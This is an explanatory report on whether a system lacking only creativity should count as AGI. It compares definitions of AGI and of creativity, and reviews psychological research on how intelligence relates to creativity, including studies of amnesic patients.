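# Whether a Lack of Creativity Alone Should Disqualify a System as AGI

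## What AGI means and what the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a broad range of mental abilities, unlike narrow systems such as chess programs, which do one thing well. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad the range must be and which people to compare the system with, so they can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. This report asks whether a system should count as AGI if it reasons, remembers, plans, reads and calculates at least as well as people do, and falls short only on tasks that call for original ideas.

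In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). A month later, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, still regarded original thought as the key requirement for AGI, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026).

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. The paper considers how future technologies might destabilise relations between armed states. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or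 military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud worried that such machines would replace people in running mines and factories, flying aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning battles, and therefore added that they need not be conscious or have any other ability "not strictly relevant to their application". Read literally, this means a system needs creativity only for jobs that people could not do without it. Running a mine might not require creativity, but planning a battle against a clever opponent probably would.

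*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, retells this history but quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". This small cut turns a definition about two sectors into one about human thought in general, which is closer to how people use the term now.

The name that spread came from Shane Legg, a former employee of Ben Goertzel who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities, and Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, puts it at "2002 or so". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the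 time. The book's description of AGI was modest about breadth, covering systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to solve problems their builders did not anticipate.

Goertzel liked the new name's association with the g factor, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He disliked its association with total generality, since every real system "will have some limitations" and handle some kinds of problem better than others.

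Those two remarks point to different meanings of "general". It can mean coverage, the ability to do a long list of things, or a common resource that underlies all of those abilities. A missing ability counts directly against coverage, but it counts against the common resource only if it is a sign that the resource itself is weak, which requires further argument.

### "Most", "almost all" and "all"

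Short definitions of AGI have multiplied since then. The web article *google just rewrote the rules for agi* criticizes how widely they differ, and quotes one from OpenAI and another from Legg. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, used a comparable standard at Davos in January 2025 for the AI he then expected within two to three years, as Kanchwala recounts in *'It's Soon'*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an educated adult as the standard. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, opened with its own definition, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

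| Whose wording | What the system must be able to do | The human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "most economically valuable work" | "humans", whom it must outperform |
| Legg | "the kinds of cognitive things" that people do | what people "can typically do" |
| Amodei | "almost all tasks" | "almost all humans", whom it must better |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | match a person's "cognitive versatility and proficiency" | "a well-educated adult" |
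| DeepMind Institute | all cognitive capabilities | the human brain |

None of these wordings mentions creativity, so whether they require it depends on whether a system must be able to do "most", "almost all" or "all" of the work. Under "most", a system with no creativity can still qualify, provided that less than half of the total work depends on creativity. OpenAI's phrase also counts only work with economic value, which includes developing a new drug but not writing a poem nobody would pay for. Under "almost all", a system without creativity qualifies only if creative work fits within the small share it is allowed to fail. Under "all", a single gap is enough to disqualify a system.

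There is a catch, which is that somebody has to decide how to count tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds a formal account around this point. In that account, nobody can call a system general without first fixing a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them (how often each kind comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and computing power. One of Majumdar's measures captures "almost all" rather well. Choose a pass mark θ and a tolerated share of failures δ. The system qualifies if, on a task drawn at random from the distribution,

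P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Under that formula, if δ is 5% and a system passes every task except creative ones, which it always fails, whether it qualifies depends on how common creative tasks are. If they make up 4% of the distribution, the system passes 96% of the time and qualifies, but at 6% the same system passes only 94% of the time and does not. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can be enough to stop a system from qualifying, because its performance can drop sharply on some clusters of tasks. Creative tasks are such a cluster for a system whose one deep gap is creativity.

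Majumdar argues that no system could solve "all" problems if the word is taken without any limit, because no algorithm can solve some of them, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop. So "all" has to mean everything on some restricted list, and the definition depends on what the list includes. Someone who defines AGI as having all human cognitive capabilities still has to decide whether creativity is a capability in its own right, a by-product of others on the list, or something too vague to list.

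The choice of human comparison matters just as much, and it can lead to the opposite answer. A typical adult can make up a bedtime story or improvise a household repair, but hardly any adult has founded a branch of physics. If the standard is what people typically do, as in Legg's wording, a system that can do the first two meets it even if it can't do the third. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly mean abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and they explicitly exclude the combined abilities of all such people, which would be superhuman. Amodei's phrase allows a system to fall short on some tasks but requires it to beat nearly everyone on the rest. If creative work is among the required tasks, average creativity would not be good enough.

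The DeepMind Institute uses the human brain as its comparison, which allows the most demanding reading. Some human brains have produced relativity and Beethoven's late quartets, so perhaps a system with all the brain's capabilities should be able to produce comparable work. But Burnell and colleagues, who work at the same company, propose a much more ordinary standard for actual measurement, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They write that even a system that outscored 99% of the sample on everything would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of what humans can do.

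Majumdar thinks the comparison with humans is a mistake. People differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People are also not especially general, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do easily. This is a fair objection to a one-sentence definition, but it is weaker against a proposal that names its sample and its tests, which is what Burnell and colleagues set out to provide.

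### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile is a list of separate scores, one for each mental ability, instead of a single verdict. Burnell and colleagues, who call it a cognitive profile, would build one by testing the system on a wide range of tasks, giving the same tasks to the human sample under the same conditions, and then calculating what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each ability. The scores measure only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so or whether the process resembles human thought.

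Here is an invented example. A score of 50% means that the system does as well as the middle person in the sample.

| Ability | Adults the system outperforms |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 99% |
| Mathematics | 97% |
| Reading and writing | 92% |
| Reasoning | 85% |
| Planning | 64% |
| Memory for new events | 58% |
| Creativity | 6% |

Researchers call a profile like this jagged, meaning that it is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. Hendrycks and colleagues found this pattern in the AI models they examined in 2025, which were strong on tasks that drew on stored knowledge and very weak at storing new memories.

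Uneven scores alone do not disqualify a system as AGI. Without the last row of the table, the scores would still run from 58% to 99%, but the system would beat the middle person at everything, so anyone who sets the bar there would have no reason to disqualify it. The creativity question concerns a system with one score below the bar, however high the others are. Burnell and colleagues say that a system with any score below the middle of the human sample shows significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. That is a prediction about performance, and deciding whether the system is AGI also requires a rule for turning the list of scores into a verdict.

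Low scores also need careful interpretation. Burnell and colleagues warn that a test may fail to isolate the ability it is meant to measure, that a badly worded prompt can lower a score, and that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. The 6% in the table could in principle reflect the test rather than the system's ability.

### What a "no" could mean

The question is whether a system is AGI if it matches or exceeds the chosen human comparison in every general mental ability except creativity, where it falls clearly short.

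The question's wording rests on three assumptions. The first is that the low creativity score is real, and the second is that it reflects a lack of ability. A system that could produce original work but usually gives safe, stock answers has a problem of propensity (what it tends to do) instead. The third assumption, which is not obviously true, is that creativity can be missing while everything else stays intact.

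Someone who answers "no" could be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

One version of the claim is conceptual. It holds that a mind without creativity is not generally intelligent, whatever anybody has written in a definition. Goertzel remarks that every real system has limitations. If a system can have some gaps and still be generally intelligent, anyone defending the conceptual claim has to explain why a lack of creativity is different. Majumdar would say that there is no fact to argue about, since a claim of AGI is undefined unless it is tied to particular tasks. That seems too quick, because "healthy" has no agreed list of tests either, and some people are still plainly not healthy. But the objection is a useful warning, because an argument about the concept can easily rest on a list of tasks that nobody has stated.

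Another claim is that the system fails a particular written definition of AGI. This is the easiest claim to check, since one can read the definition and apply its scoring rule. It is also the most limited. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, so a shortfall in any ability they test is enough to disqualify a system, while OpenAI's definition says "most" and so allows some shortfalls. The same system could fail the first definition and pass the second without contradiction, and neither result would show which definition is better.

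The last is whether calling the system AGI would mislead people even if it meets a reasonable definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since drifted. A minister who hears that AGI has arrived may expect new medicines and new physics from it, and may cut a research budget as a result. Whether people are misled depends on what they infer from the term, which is a matter for surveys more than for philosophy. The label is false if the definition excludes the system, but if it is true and only misleading, it may be enough to add a few words, such as "AGI, but poor at original work".

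People switch between these claims without noticing, which makes some disputes about AGI bigger than they need to be. For example, a company can be right that its system meets the company's own definition of AGI, while a critic is also right that the announcement will mislead the public.

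## What counts as creativity

People use different definitions of creativity when they say that an AI system isn't creative. Some mean that its work is stale. Others object to how the system produces its work, and would call the system uncreative even if the work were brilliant. Which people count as creative also depends on the definition.

### Novelty and value

Most psychologists who define creativity call a product creative if it is both new and valuable. They call this the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, by the psychologist Simonton (2012), uses two inventions to show why a product needs both qualities. A wheel invented today would be very useful but thousands of years old, while an aeroplane made entirely of cinder blocks would be new but unable to fly.

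If creativity were novelty plus usefulness, both inventions would score well, each on the strength of its one good quality. Simonton therefore multiplies, and adds surprise as another factor:

C = N × U × S,

where C is creativity, N is novelty, U is usefulness and S is surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. The answer to a multiplication sum is useful but neither new nor surprising, while a string of jumbled words can be new and surprising and no use to anyone. Between the extremes, a strength can offset a weakness. An idea with N = 0.5, U = 1 and S = 0.5 scores 0.25, and so does one with N = 1, U = 0.5 and S = 0.5. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, prefer a weighted geometric mean of originality and effectiveness, which also falls to zero when either is missing but can give them different weights in different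 settings.

The surprise factor, S, comes from patent law, which protects an invention only if it would not have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. An idea that a specialist could reach by applying known methods scores low on S, even if nobody has had it before. A test that counts only unusual answers therefore measures just one of the three factors, and a system could do well on it by writing nonsense.

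Critics object to the value condition because a new way of cheating investors can be creative without being good. The philosopher Berys Gaut requires only that a thing be good of its kind, so a creative swindle has to work as a swindle. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even that requirement. They would call an elaborate torture device creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to torture them. This dispute has limited bearing on testing AI, because any scored task needs some standard of success, and "good of its kind" provides one.

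### New to whom, and new in what way

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton's calculus would have been creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. A student who works out alone that free will might be compatible with determinism is also being creative, although philosophers have defended that view for millennia. An idea that nobody has had before is also new to its author, so being new to the person is the basic requirement.

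Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Pegasus is a horse with wings, and Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- Exploring means finding something new within a "conceptual space", which is a set of elements and the rules for putting them together. Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", and English grammar had always allowed that many adjectives.
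- Transforming means changing the rules, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. Schoenberg gave up the rule that music should return at the end to its opening key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

How an idea comes about is separate from whom it is new to. Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system only combined existing ideas, but it was new to history. A teenager who discovers atonal music at the piano without having heard of Schoenberg transforms a conceptual space, but the idea is new only to her.

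Whether something counts as transforming also depends on how broadly one defines the space. Lobachevsky broke the rules of Euclid's geometry, but one could equally say that he explored the larger space of possible sets of axioms. Anyone who claims that AI can only explore should therefore define the space in advance. Otherwise, a critic can redescribe almost any result as exploration by choosing a larger space.

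None of this measures how much an idea matters to other people. The psychologists James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto proposed a scale for that in 2009. Psychologists already contrasted everyday "little-c" creativity with the eminent "Big-C" kind, which left no obvious place for a child's discovery or for a good designer whom nobody has heard of. Kaufman and Beghetto added a level for each:

- Mini-c is a private insight, such as a pupil's own way of picturing fractions, which may mean nothing to anyone else.
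- Little-c is everyday creativity that other people can recognise, such as an improvised repair.
- Pro-c is original work at a professional standard, which usually takes years of training.
- Big-C is work that changes a field, as relativity changed physics.

Being new to history does not put an idea high on this scale. A long shopping list is probably new to history.

### Judging the product or the process

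A judge can often assess novelty and value from the work alone, and the psychologist Teresa Amabile thinks that should be enough. She writes, "Judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes this passage as the clearest statement of the product view.

In Gaut's well-known counterexample, you knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but few people would call you creative. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, conclude that a process condition is necessary, meaning that something counts as creative only if it came about in the right way. They add that listeners would take the sentence "this sunset is creative" for nonsense.

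The choice between product and process matters for AGI because a capability profile records what a system accomplishes, not how. Suppose a critic agrees that a system writes excellent, original novels but denies that it is creative because it lacks the right inner process. That lack would not lower any of the system's scores. To disqualify the system as AGI, the critic would have to argue that the process is itself part of general intelligence, and no evidence about the quality of the novels could settle that.

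### Lovelace's objection and the Lovelace Test

The classic process objection to machine creativity comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". On this view, whoever wrote the instructions deserves the credit for anything original in the output.

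In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine cannot originate anything. He restated it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him, because someone can know the instructions without knowing everything that follows from them. He also applied the objection to people, asking who can be sure that their original work did not simply grow from what they were taught.

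Surprise alone is too easy a test of creativity to pass. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulation that rewarded average ground speed over ten seconds. He wanted them to learn to walk, but some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which the simulation counted as speed. The result was unexpected, but it was due in large part to a badly chosen scoring rule.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a harder case for Lovelace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned from 28.4 million moves by professional players and then from about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. Its programmers could not have ordered its best moves because they did not know them. They did know how to order it to learn, so Lovelace's claim is still literally true, but only in the way that a teacher's instructions account for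 what a pupil does years later.

In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the objection into a test. They thought that Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had mainly encouraged programmers to build shallow tricks. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out their conditions. An artificial agent passes if:

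1. it produces some output;
2. it can repeat the process that led to the output, which rules out a hardware fluke; and
3. its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives a fuller version of the last condition, in which the explanation must appeal to the agent's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

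Riedl reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designer cannot explain. Anyone with the resources to build the machine could also, given enough time, work out how it reached its output. This would be true even of a machine that learns, because the designer could deduce what data would have led to that output.

The test's principle can also be applied to people, although the test itself strictly cannot, because nobody designed them. If Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights* had causes, such as her reading, her upbringing and the state of her brain, then an observer with enough knowledge and time could explain how she came to write it, and she would fail for the same reason as the machine. Saying that her ideas arose partly by chance doesn't help, because the spilled paint was disqualified for being a product of luck.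 Anyone who wants to fail every machine and pass Brontë has to believe that human creativity is beyond this kind of explanation. Two of the test's designers do hold that human literary creativity is beyond computation, but someone who already believes that doesn't need the test to rule out machines.

On a milder reading, the test concerns only what people can explain at present. Brontë passes it for now, but a large neural network might pass too. Its engineers know its architecture and how they trained it, but they cannot trace step by step why it wrote a particular sentence. If "it learned patterns from a lot of text" is a good enough explanation for the network, then "she grew up reading Byron and Scott" should be good enough for Brontë. The milder reading also has the odd result that the same poem could stop being creative when science advanced. The test therefore does not separate people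 from machines on either reading, unless one assumes the difference at the start.

Riedl replaces the Lovelace Test with one that doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain how the system produced its work. A human evaluator picks a type of work and a set of constraints, such as a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. A referee can veto demands that an average person could not meet. Each evaluator keeps adding constraints until the agent fails, and the agent's score is the average number of rounds it passes. The work doesn't have to be beautiful or any better than an unskilled amateur's. The test measures little-c creativity by its products, and a system could score very highly without being capable of Pro-c work.

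### Whether creativity requires intentions

Among process conditions, philosophers most often defend intentional agency, which usually means acting on conscious goals. This condition explains why the spilled paint does not count as creative. It also fits the use of "creative" as praise, since people do not normally deserve praise for what they did not mean to do.

Pearson and colleagues think creativity should not require intentions. They first point to specialists who call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions. They also searched Google Books and a collection of online news for "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer", and report a sharp rise in "creative AI" in books from about 2017. The search results are weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, a writer might use the phrase to deny that AI is creative, and it can also just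 mean software for creative work. Even if many writers do call AI creative, they may be misusing the word.

Pearson and colleagues are more convincing when they explain why intention seemed necessary. The visitor who knocks over the paints has no ability to repeat the result. In their view, an agent is creative if its internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a goal-directed way and not at random. Good evidence of this ability includes a stated intention, repeated success, a sensible account afterwards of how the work came about, and skill at getting round obstacles, but none of these is essential. They argue that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, people would call it creative without knowing anything about its intentions. Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it carefully and it contains many smaller creative feats, so she could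 almost certainly have written another.

Pearson and colleagues reject the idea that the intentions behind AI output belong to the programmers and the people who write the prompts, because none of these people can foresee the output well enough to have intended it. This argument is more convincing for someone who writes a one-line prompt than for someone who spends days refining an image to match a picture they already have in mind.

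The view that creativity is an ability suits the AGI question, because tests can measure abilities. But some philosophers count people as creative only if they also tend to use the ability when they have the chance. A system that can be original when pushed, but rarely is otherwise, would be creative on the first view but not on the second.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) apply both standards to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, use tools and react to the results. They find that agents' output can be creative in combining ideas and exploring a conceptual space, but doubt that the output of early 2026 systems can transform such a space. They find that agents lack creativity of process because they have no motivation of their own and work only on what people give them, do not carry lessons from one task into the next, and have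 no intentions or personality. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace all these limits on process to a lack of consciousness.

At least two of these three requirements look doubtful. Paul MacCready, who built a prize-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977, said he took up the problem because he needed the prize money to pay off debts, and people don't think less of the invention for it. Lasting learning is valuable, but Hendrycks and colleagues already score the storage of new memories as a separate ability, so counting it under creativity too would penalise the same weakness twice.

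A definition of creativity can keep a process condition without requiring consciousness. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, sets ten requirements, most of which describe a repeated cycle. The machine perceives a situation, identifies what is wrong with it, intervenes, observes the consequences and revises its view of the problem. Researchers could test for much of this cycle, and it would exclude a system that produces one clever design without grasping what the design is for. But Zeng also includes ethical requirements for value-based judgement and for living well alongside people. People readily call a human fraudster creative, but a machine that devised an ingenious fraud would fail these ethical requirements, even if it carried out the rest of the cycle well.

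### Naming the failure

Perhaps no definition will cover all of this. Guerzhoy's 2026 workshop paper, *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, treats creativity as a family resemblance, a set of overlapping cases with no one feature common to all. In this view, creativity is also a property of a machine together with the data it has seen, never of a single product. Anyone seeking a definition would therefore have to compare complicated programs and the enormous amounts of data behind them.

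Guerzhoy compares defining creativity to defining what makes a good SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Good solvers exist, but they work well only on some kinds of input, and nobody has a formal account of what makes them good. He adds that the same difficulty applies to general intelligence insofar as it includes creativity. He argues that a definition might be out of reach but does not claim to prove it.

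Franceschelli and Musolesi note that language models train on text that covers almost the entire web. A child who makes up a story about a dragon that is afraid of fire has had a new idea, even if many writers had it earlier. A model that has trained on those writers' stories may only be repeating them, so the same story can be creative from the child but not from the model. Novelty to history is even harder to establish, because it requires comparing the work with everything anyone has ever produced, and failing to find a precedent doesn't prove that none exists.

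*The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* recommends separating institutional, existential and scientific ideas of creativity, on the grounds that one word serves all three purposes badly. For a dispute about AGI, it is more useful to separate the ways a system can fail. The table lists these failures from rarest to most common among adults, based on rough judgement rather than a count. A failure near the top sets a system apart from almost everyone, while one near the bottom does not make it less general than a typical person. Failures near the bottom still matter to those who compare AI with the best human minds.

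| What "not creative" may mean | Adults who share the failure | Does it show in the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Has no conscious intentions | Almost none | Not necessarily |
| Never has an idea that is new to it (no mini-c) | Almost none | Yes, if one knows what it has already seen |
| Cannot find new and useful answers to everyday problems (no little-c) | Few | Yes |
| Can be original but usually gives stock answers | Many | Yes, in ordinary use |
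| Cannot do original work at a professional standard (no Pro-c) | Most | Yes |
| Cannot change a field (no Big-C) | Nearly all | Yes, but often only years later |
| Cannot have an idea that nobody could ever explain (the strict Lovelace Test) | All, if human ideas have causes | No |

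## Whether creativity can be missing on its own

The question of disqualification arises only if a system could reason, plan and learn as well as people do and still fail at creativity. That depends on how separate creativity is from other abilities. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, mostly by comparing scores on intelligence tests with scores on tests of divergent thinking, in which people give many different answers to an open question, such as what a brick could be used for.

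### Intelligence and divergent thinking

In 2005, the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim pooled the results of 21 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking. A correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. The combined sample was 45,880 people, according to RIOT IQ (2026), a company that sells intelligence tests. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies, with 34,610 people in total, and found an average of 0.25.

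The increase comes from a correction for measurement error. Luck affects every test score, and it makes two abilities look less closely related than they are. To undo this, Gerwig and colleagues divided each correlation by a factor that depends on how reliable the two tests are:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

The correction used average reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.79 for studies that did not report them, which would raise an observed correlation of 0.19 to 0.24. Without the correction, the studies from Kim's period averaged 0.19, close to Kim's figure.

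The correlation also depends on how researchers run the test. It was 0.20 when they only counted ideas, and between 0.31 and 0.37 when they told people to be creative, scored the originality of the answers and ran the session like an exam. When they presented the tasks as a game, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero.

Other measures of creativity give a similar range. *Cognitive ability and creativity* (Serban, Kepes and colleagues, 2023) included creative personality and finished products as well as divergent thinking. Across 135 samples totaling 65,829 adults, it found a correlation with intelligence of 0.27, or 0.33 after correction. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of only 0.16 for real creative achievement, with a stronger link in science than in the arts. *A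 Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) cites four higher estimates, between 0.40 and 0.51, and attributes many of the lower figures to tests that were too narrow or too mixed.

With correlations of this size, some people with high IQs will still be poor at divergent thinking. If both scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.25, about 30% of people with an IQ of 130 would be below average at divergent thinking, and about one in 60 would be in the bottom 6%, like the system in the first section's invented capability profile. If the true correlation is 0.5, only about one in 630 would be that low. The profile is therefore unusual in people, but how unusual depends heavily on the true correlation.

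None of this shows that intelligence can exist without any creativity. Gerwig and colleagues included only healthy participants, who presumably all have some creativity. Intelligence could require a minimum amount of creativity even if the two are only weakly correlated among such people.

### Whether creativity needs a minimum of intelligence

Much more research has examined the reverse question, whether creativity depends on intelligence. According to Weiss and colleagues, the psychologist J. P. Guilford thought that a high IQ is "almost a necessary condition" for high divergent thinking but does not guarantee it. If so, a chart with intelligence along the bottom and creativity up the side should show a triangle, with low-IQ people all near the bottom and high-IQ people spread from bottom to top. Guilford and Christensen found that shape in 20 of their 25 charts for tasks about word meanings.

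Later researchers turned Guilford's triangular pattern into the threshold hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and creativity rise together up to an IQ of about 120 and that the link weakens or disappears above that. This is a different claim, because the spread of creativity scores can widen steadily as IQ rises, without a break at 120. Guilford looked for a break and found none.

Tests have given the threshold little support. Kim found correlations between IQ and creativity of 0.235 below an IQ of 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference that chance could explain. Weiss and colleagues applied three statistical methods to two samples, of 456 and 438 people, found no threshold with any of them, and recommended that researchers drop the idea. They explain that earlier studies may have found one by mistake because splitting a sample at 120 leaves a small upper group with a narrow range of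 IQs, which lowers the correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same.

Researchers who search for a break without fixing its position in advance sometimes find one, but at different IQs. Among 568 Chinese children, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, found breaks at an IQ of 109 for the number and variety of ideas and 117 for their originality. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, tested 9,358 students in Hong Kong and found no break at 120. Their best-fitting break was near 102. Below it, ten extra IQ points went with about one more idea, and above it with about 0.3 more. But this model fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the sample came from an enrichment programme with an average IQ of about 120, which makes it poorly suited to locating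 a break near 102. The researchers also counted ideas without scoring their originality.

Guilford's original claim, that creativity plotted against intelligence forms a triangle, matters more for AGI than the threshold does. Some highly intelligent people produce few original ideas, which puts them in the bottom right-hand corner. Creative people with very low intelligence, who would fill the top left-hand corner, seem to be rare.

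### Originality as a kind of retrieval

Hendrycks and colleagues base their AGI tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that draws on a century of test data. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones, and it has no broad ability called creativity. Originality is a narrow ability within retrieval fluency, the speed and ease of producing ideas, words or solutions from what one already knows. Retrieval fluency also includes abilities such as listing words that begin with a given letter.

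It makes sense to group originality with memory retrieval, because a person thinking of uses for a brick begins by searching memory. Gerwig and colleagues note that word-listing tasks draw on both knowledge and a strategy for searching it, and that retrieval ability has a moderate to strong relationship with the quality of people's ideas. Serban and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between broad retrieval ability and creativity, compared with 0.18 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 0.12 for memory and learning. But the retrieval figure is based on only three samples and 442 people.

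If originality depends on retrieving memories, someone with damaged memory might lose much of it and keep a normal IQ. Researchers can test this by studying people with amnesia.

### Creativity in people with amnesia

People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form new long-term memories. Melissa Duff and colleagues gave the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a standard set of tasks with words and drawings, to five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Rubin co-wrote the study and gives its results in *Cognitive Neuroscience Methodologies Provide Insight into Medial Temporal Lobe Contributions to Perception* (2013).

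| Test | Average of the five patients | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (IQ) | 95.4 (range 84 to 106) | 100, the population average |
| General memory | 59.0 | 100, the population average |
| Creativity with words | 57.0 | 101.7, the average of ten healthy people |
| Creativity with drawings | 74.6 | 101.8, the average of ten healthy people |

The patients' average creativity scores were in the 3rd percentile of the United States population for words and the 13th for drawings. One patient, when asked for uses for cardboard boxes, thought of two, recycling them and making a fort. The healthy person matched to that patient listed 26, including a suit of armour. In another task, participants drew a picture around a large oval. One healthy person drew a golf course with a car park sign, a sand trap and Tiger Woods with his caddy, while one patient spent the full ten minutes turning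 the oval into a bug.

The patients could see the instructions and materials throughout, so forgetting the task does not explain their low scores. Their IQs were also ordinary, which shows that creativity can be impaired separately from what IQ tests measure. However, there were only five patients and their results varied, with at least one reaching the 42nd percentile for drawings, not far below average.

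The five patients with hippocampal damage had memory about as poor as their verbal creativity, so theirs is not a case of creativity failing alone. Three of them also did very badly at listing words that begin with a given letter, but one of those three was the most creative of the five, so poor word-finding can't be the whole explanation. *What relates newspaper, definite, and clothing?* (Warren, Kurczek and Duff, 2016) reports that hippocampal damage also impairs convergent problem solving, in which there is one right answer, as in the puzzle in the title, whose answer is "article".

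Memory loss can also impair imagination. Henry Molaison, long known to researchers as H.M., lost most of his ability to form memories after surgery in 1953. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when a researcher asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". A review, *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, traces both kinds of difficulty to an impaired ability to combine stored memories in new ways.

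That explanation is probably too simple. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients to work out how events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people, with only a subtle difference, and could take a situation apart, add elements and recombine them. So they could still make some new combinations, at least when given a situation to start from.

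The amnesia studies show that a person can have an ordinary IQ and very low creativity, but these patients also had impaired memory. A system with the same profile would fail on memory too, so someone could deny that it was AGI without mentioning creativity.

### Whether creativity consists of other abilities

A more basic reason to doubt that creativity could be missing on its own is that novelty and quality, the usual marks of creative work, can be seen as general features of intelligent behaviour, as Burnell and colleagues note. They suggest instead testing the processes that creativity draws on, including knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to switch ways of thinking and come up with a wide variety of ideas.

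If creativity consists of such abilities, a system with no creativity at all would have to be deficient in them. A system that could never have an idea that was new to it could not plan a route around a closed bridge unless it had already stored one. It could not guess why a program had crashed unless it had seen the same explanation before. Psychologists define fluid intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so this system would do badly on tests of reasoning as well as tests of creativity.

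If a system could solve every unfamiliar problem by mechanical calculation, the way a satnav finds new routes, it would be able to produce new and useful answers. Few people would call a satnav creative, but this system would lack creativity only under definitions that also require the right kind of process.

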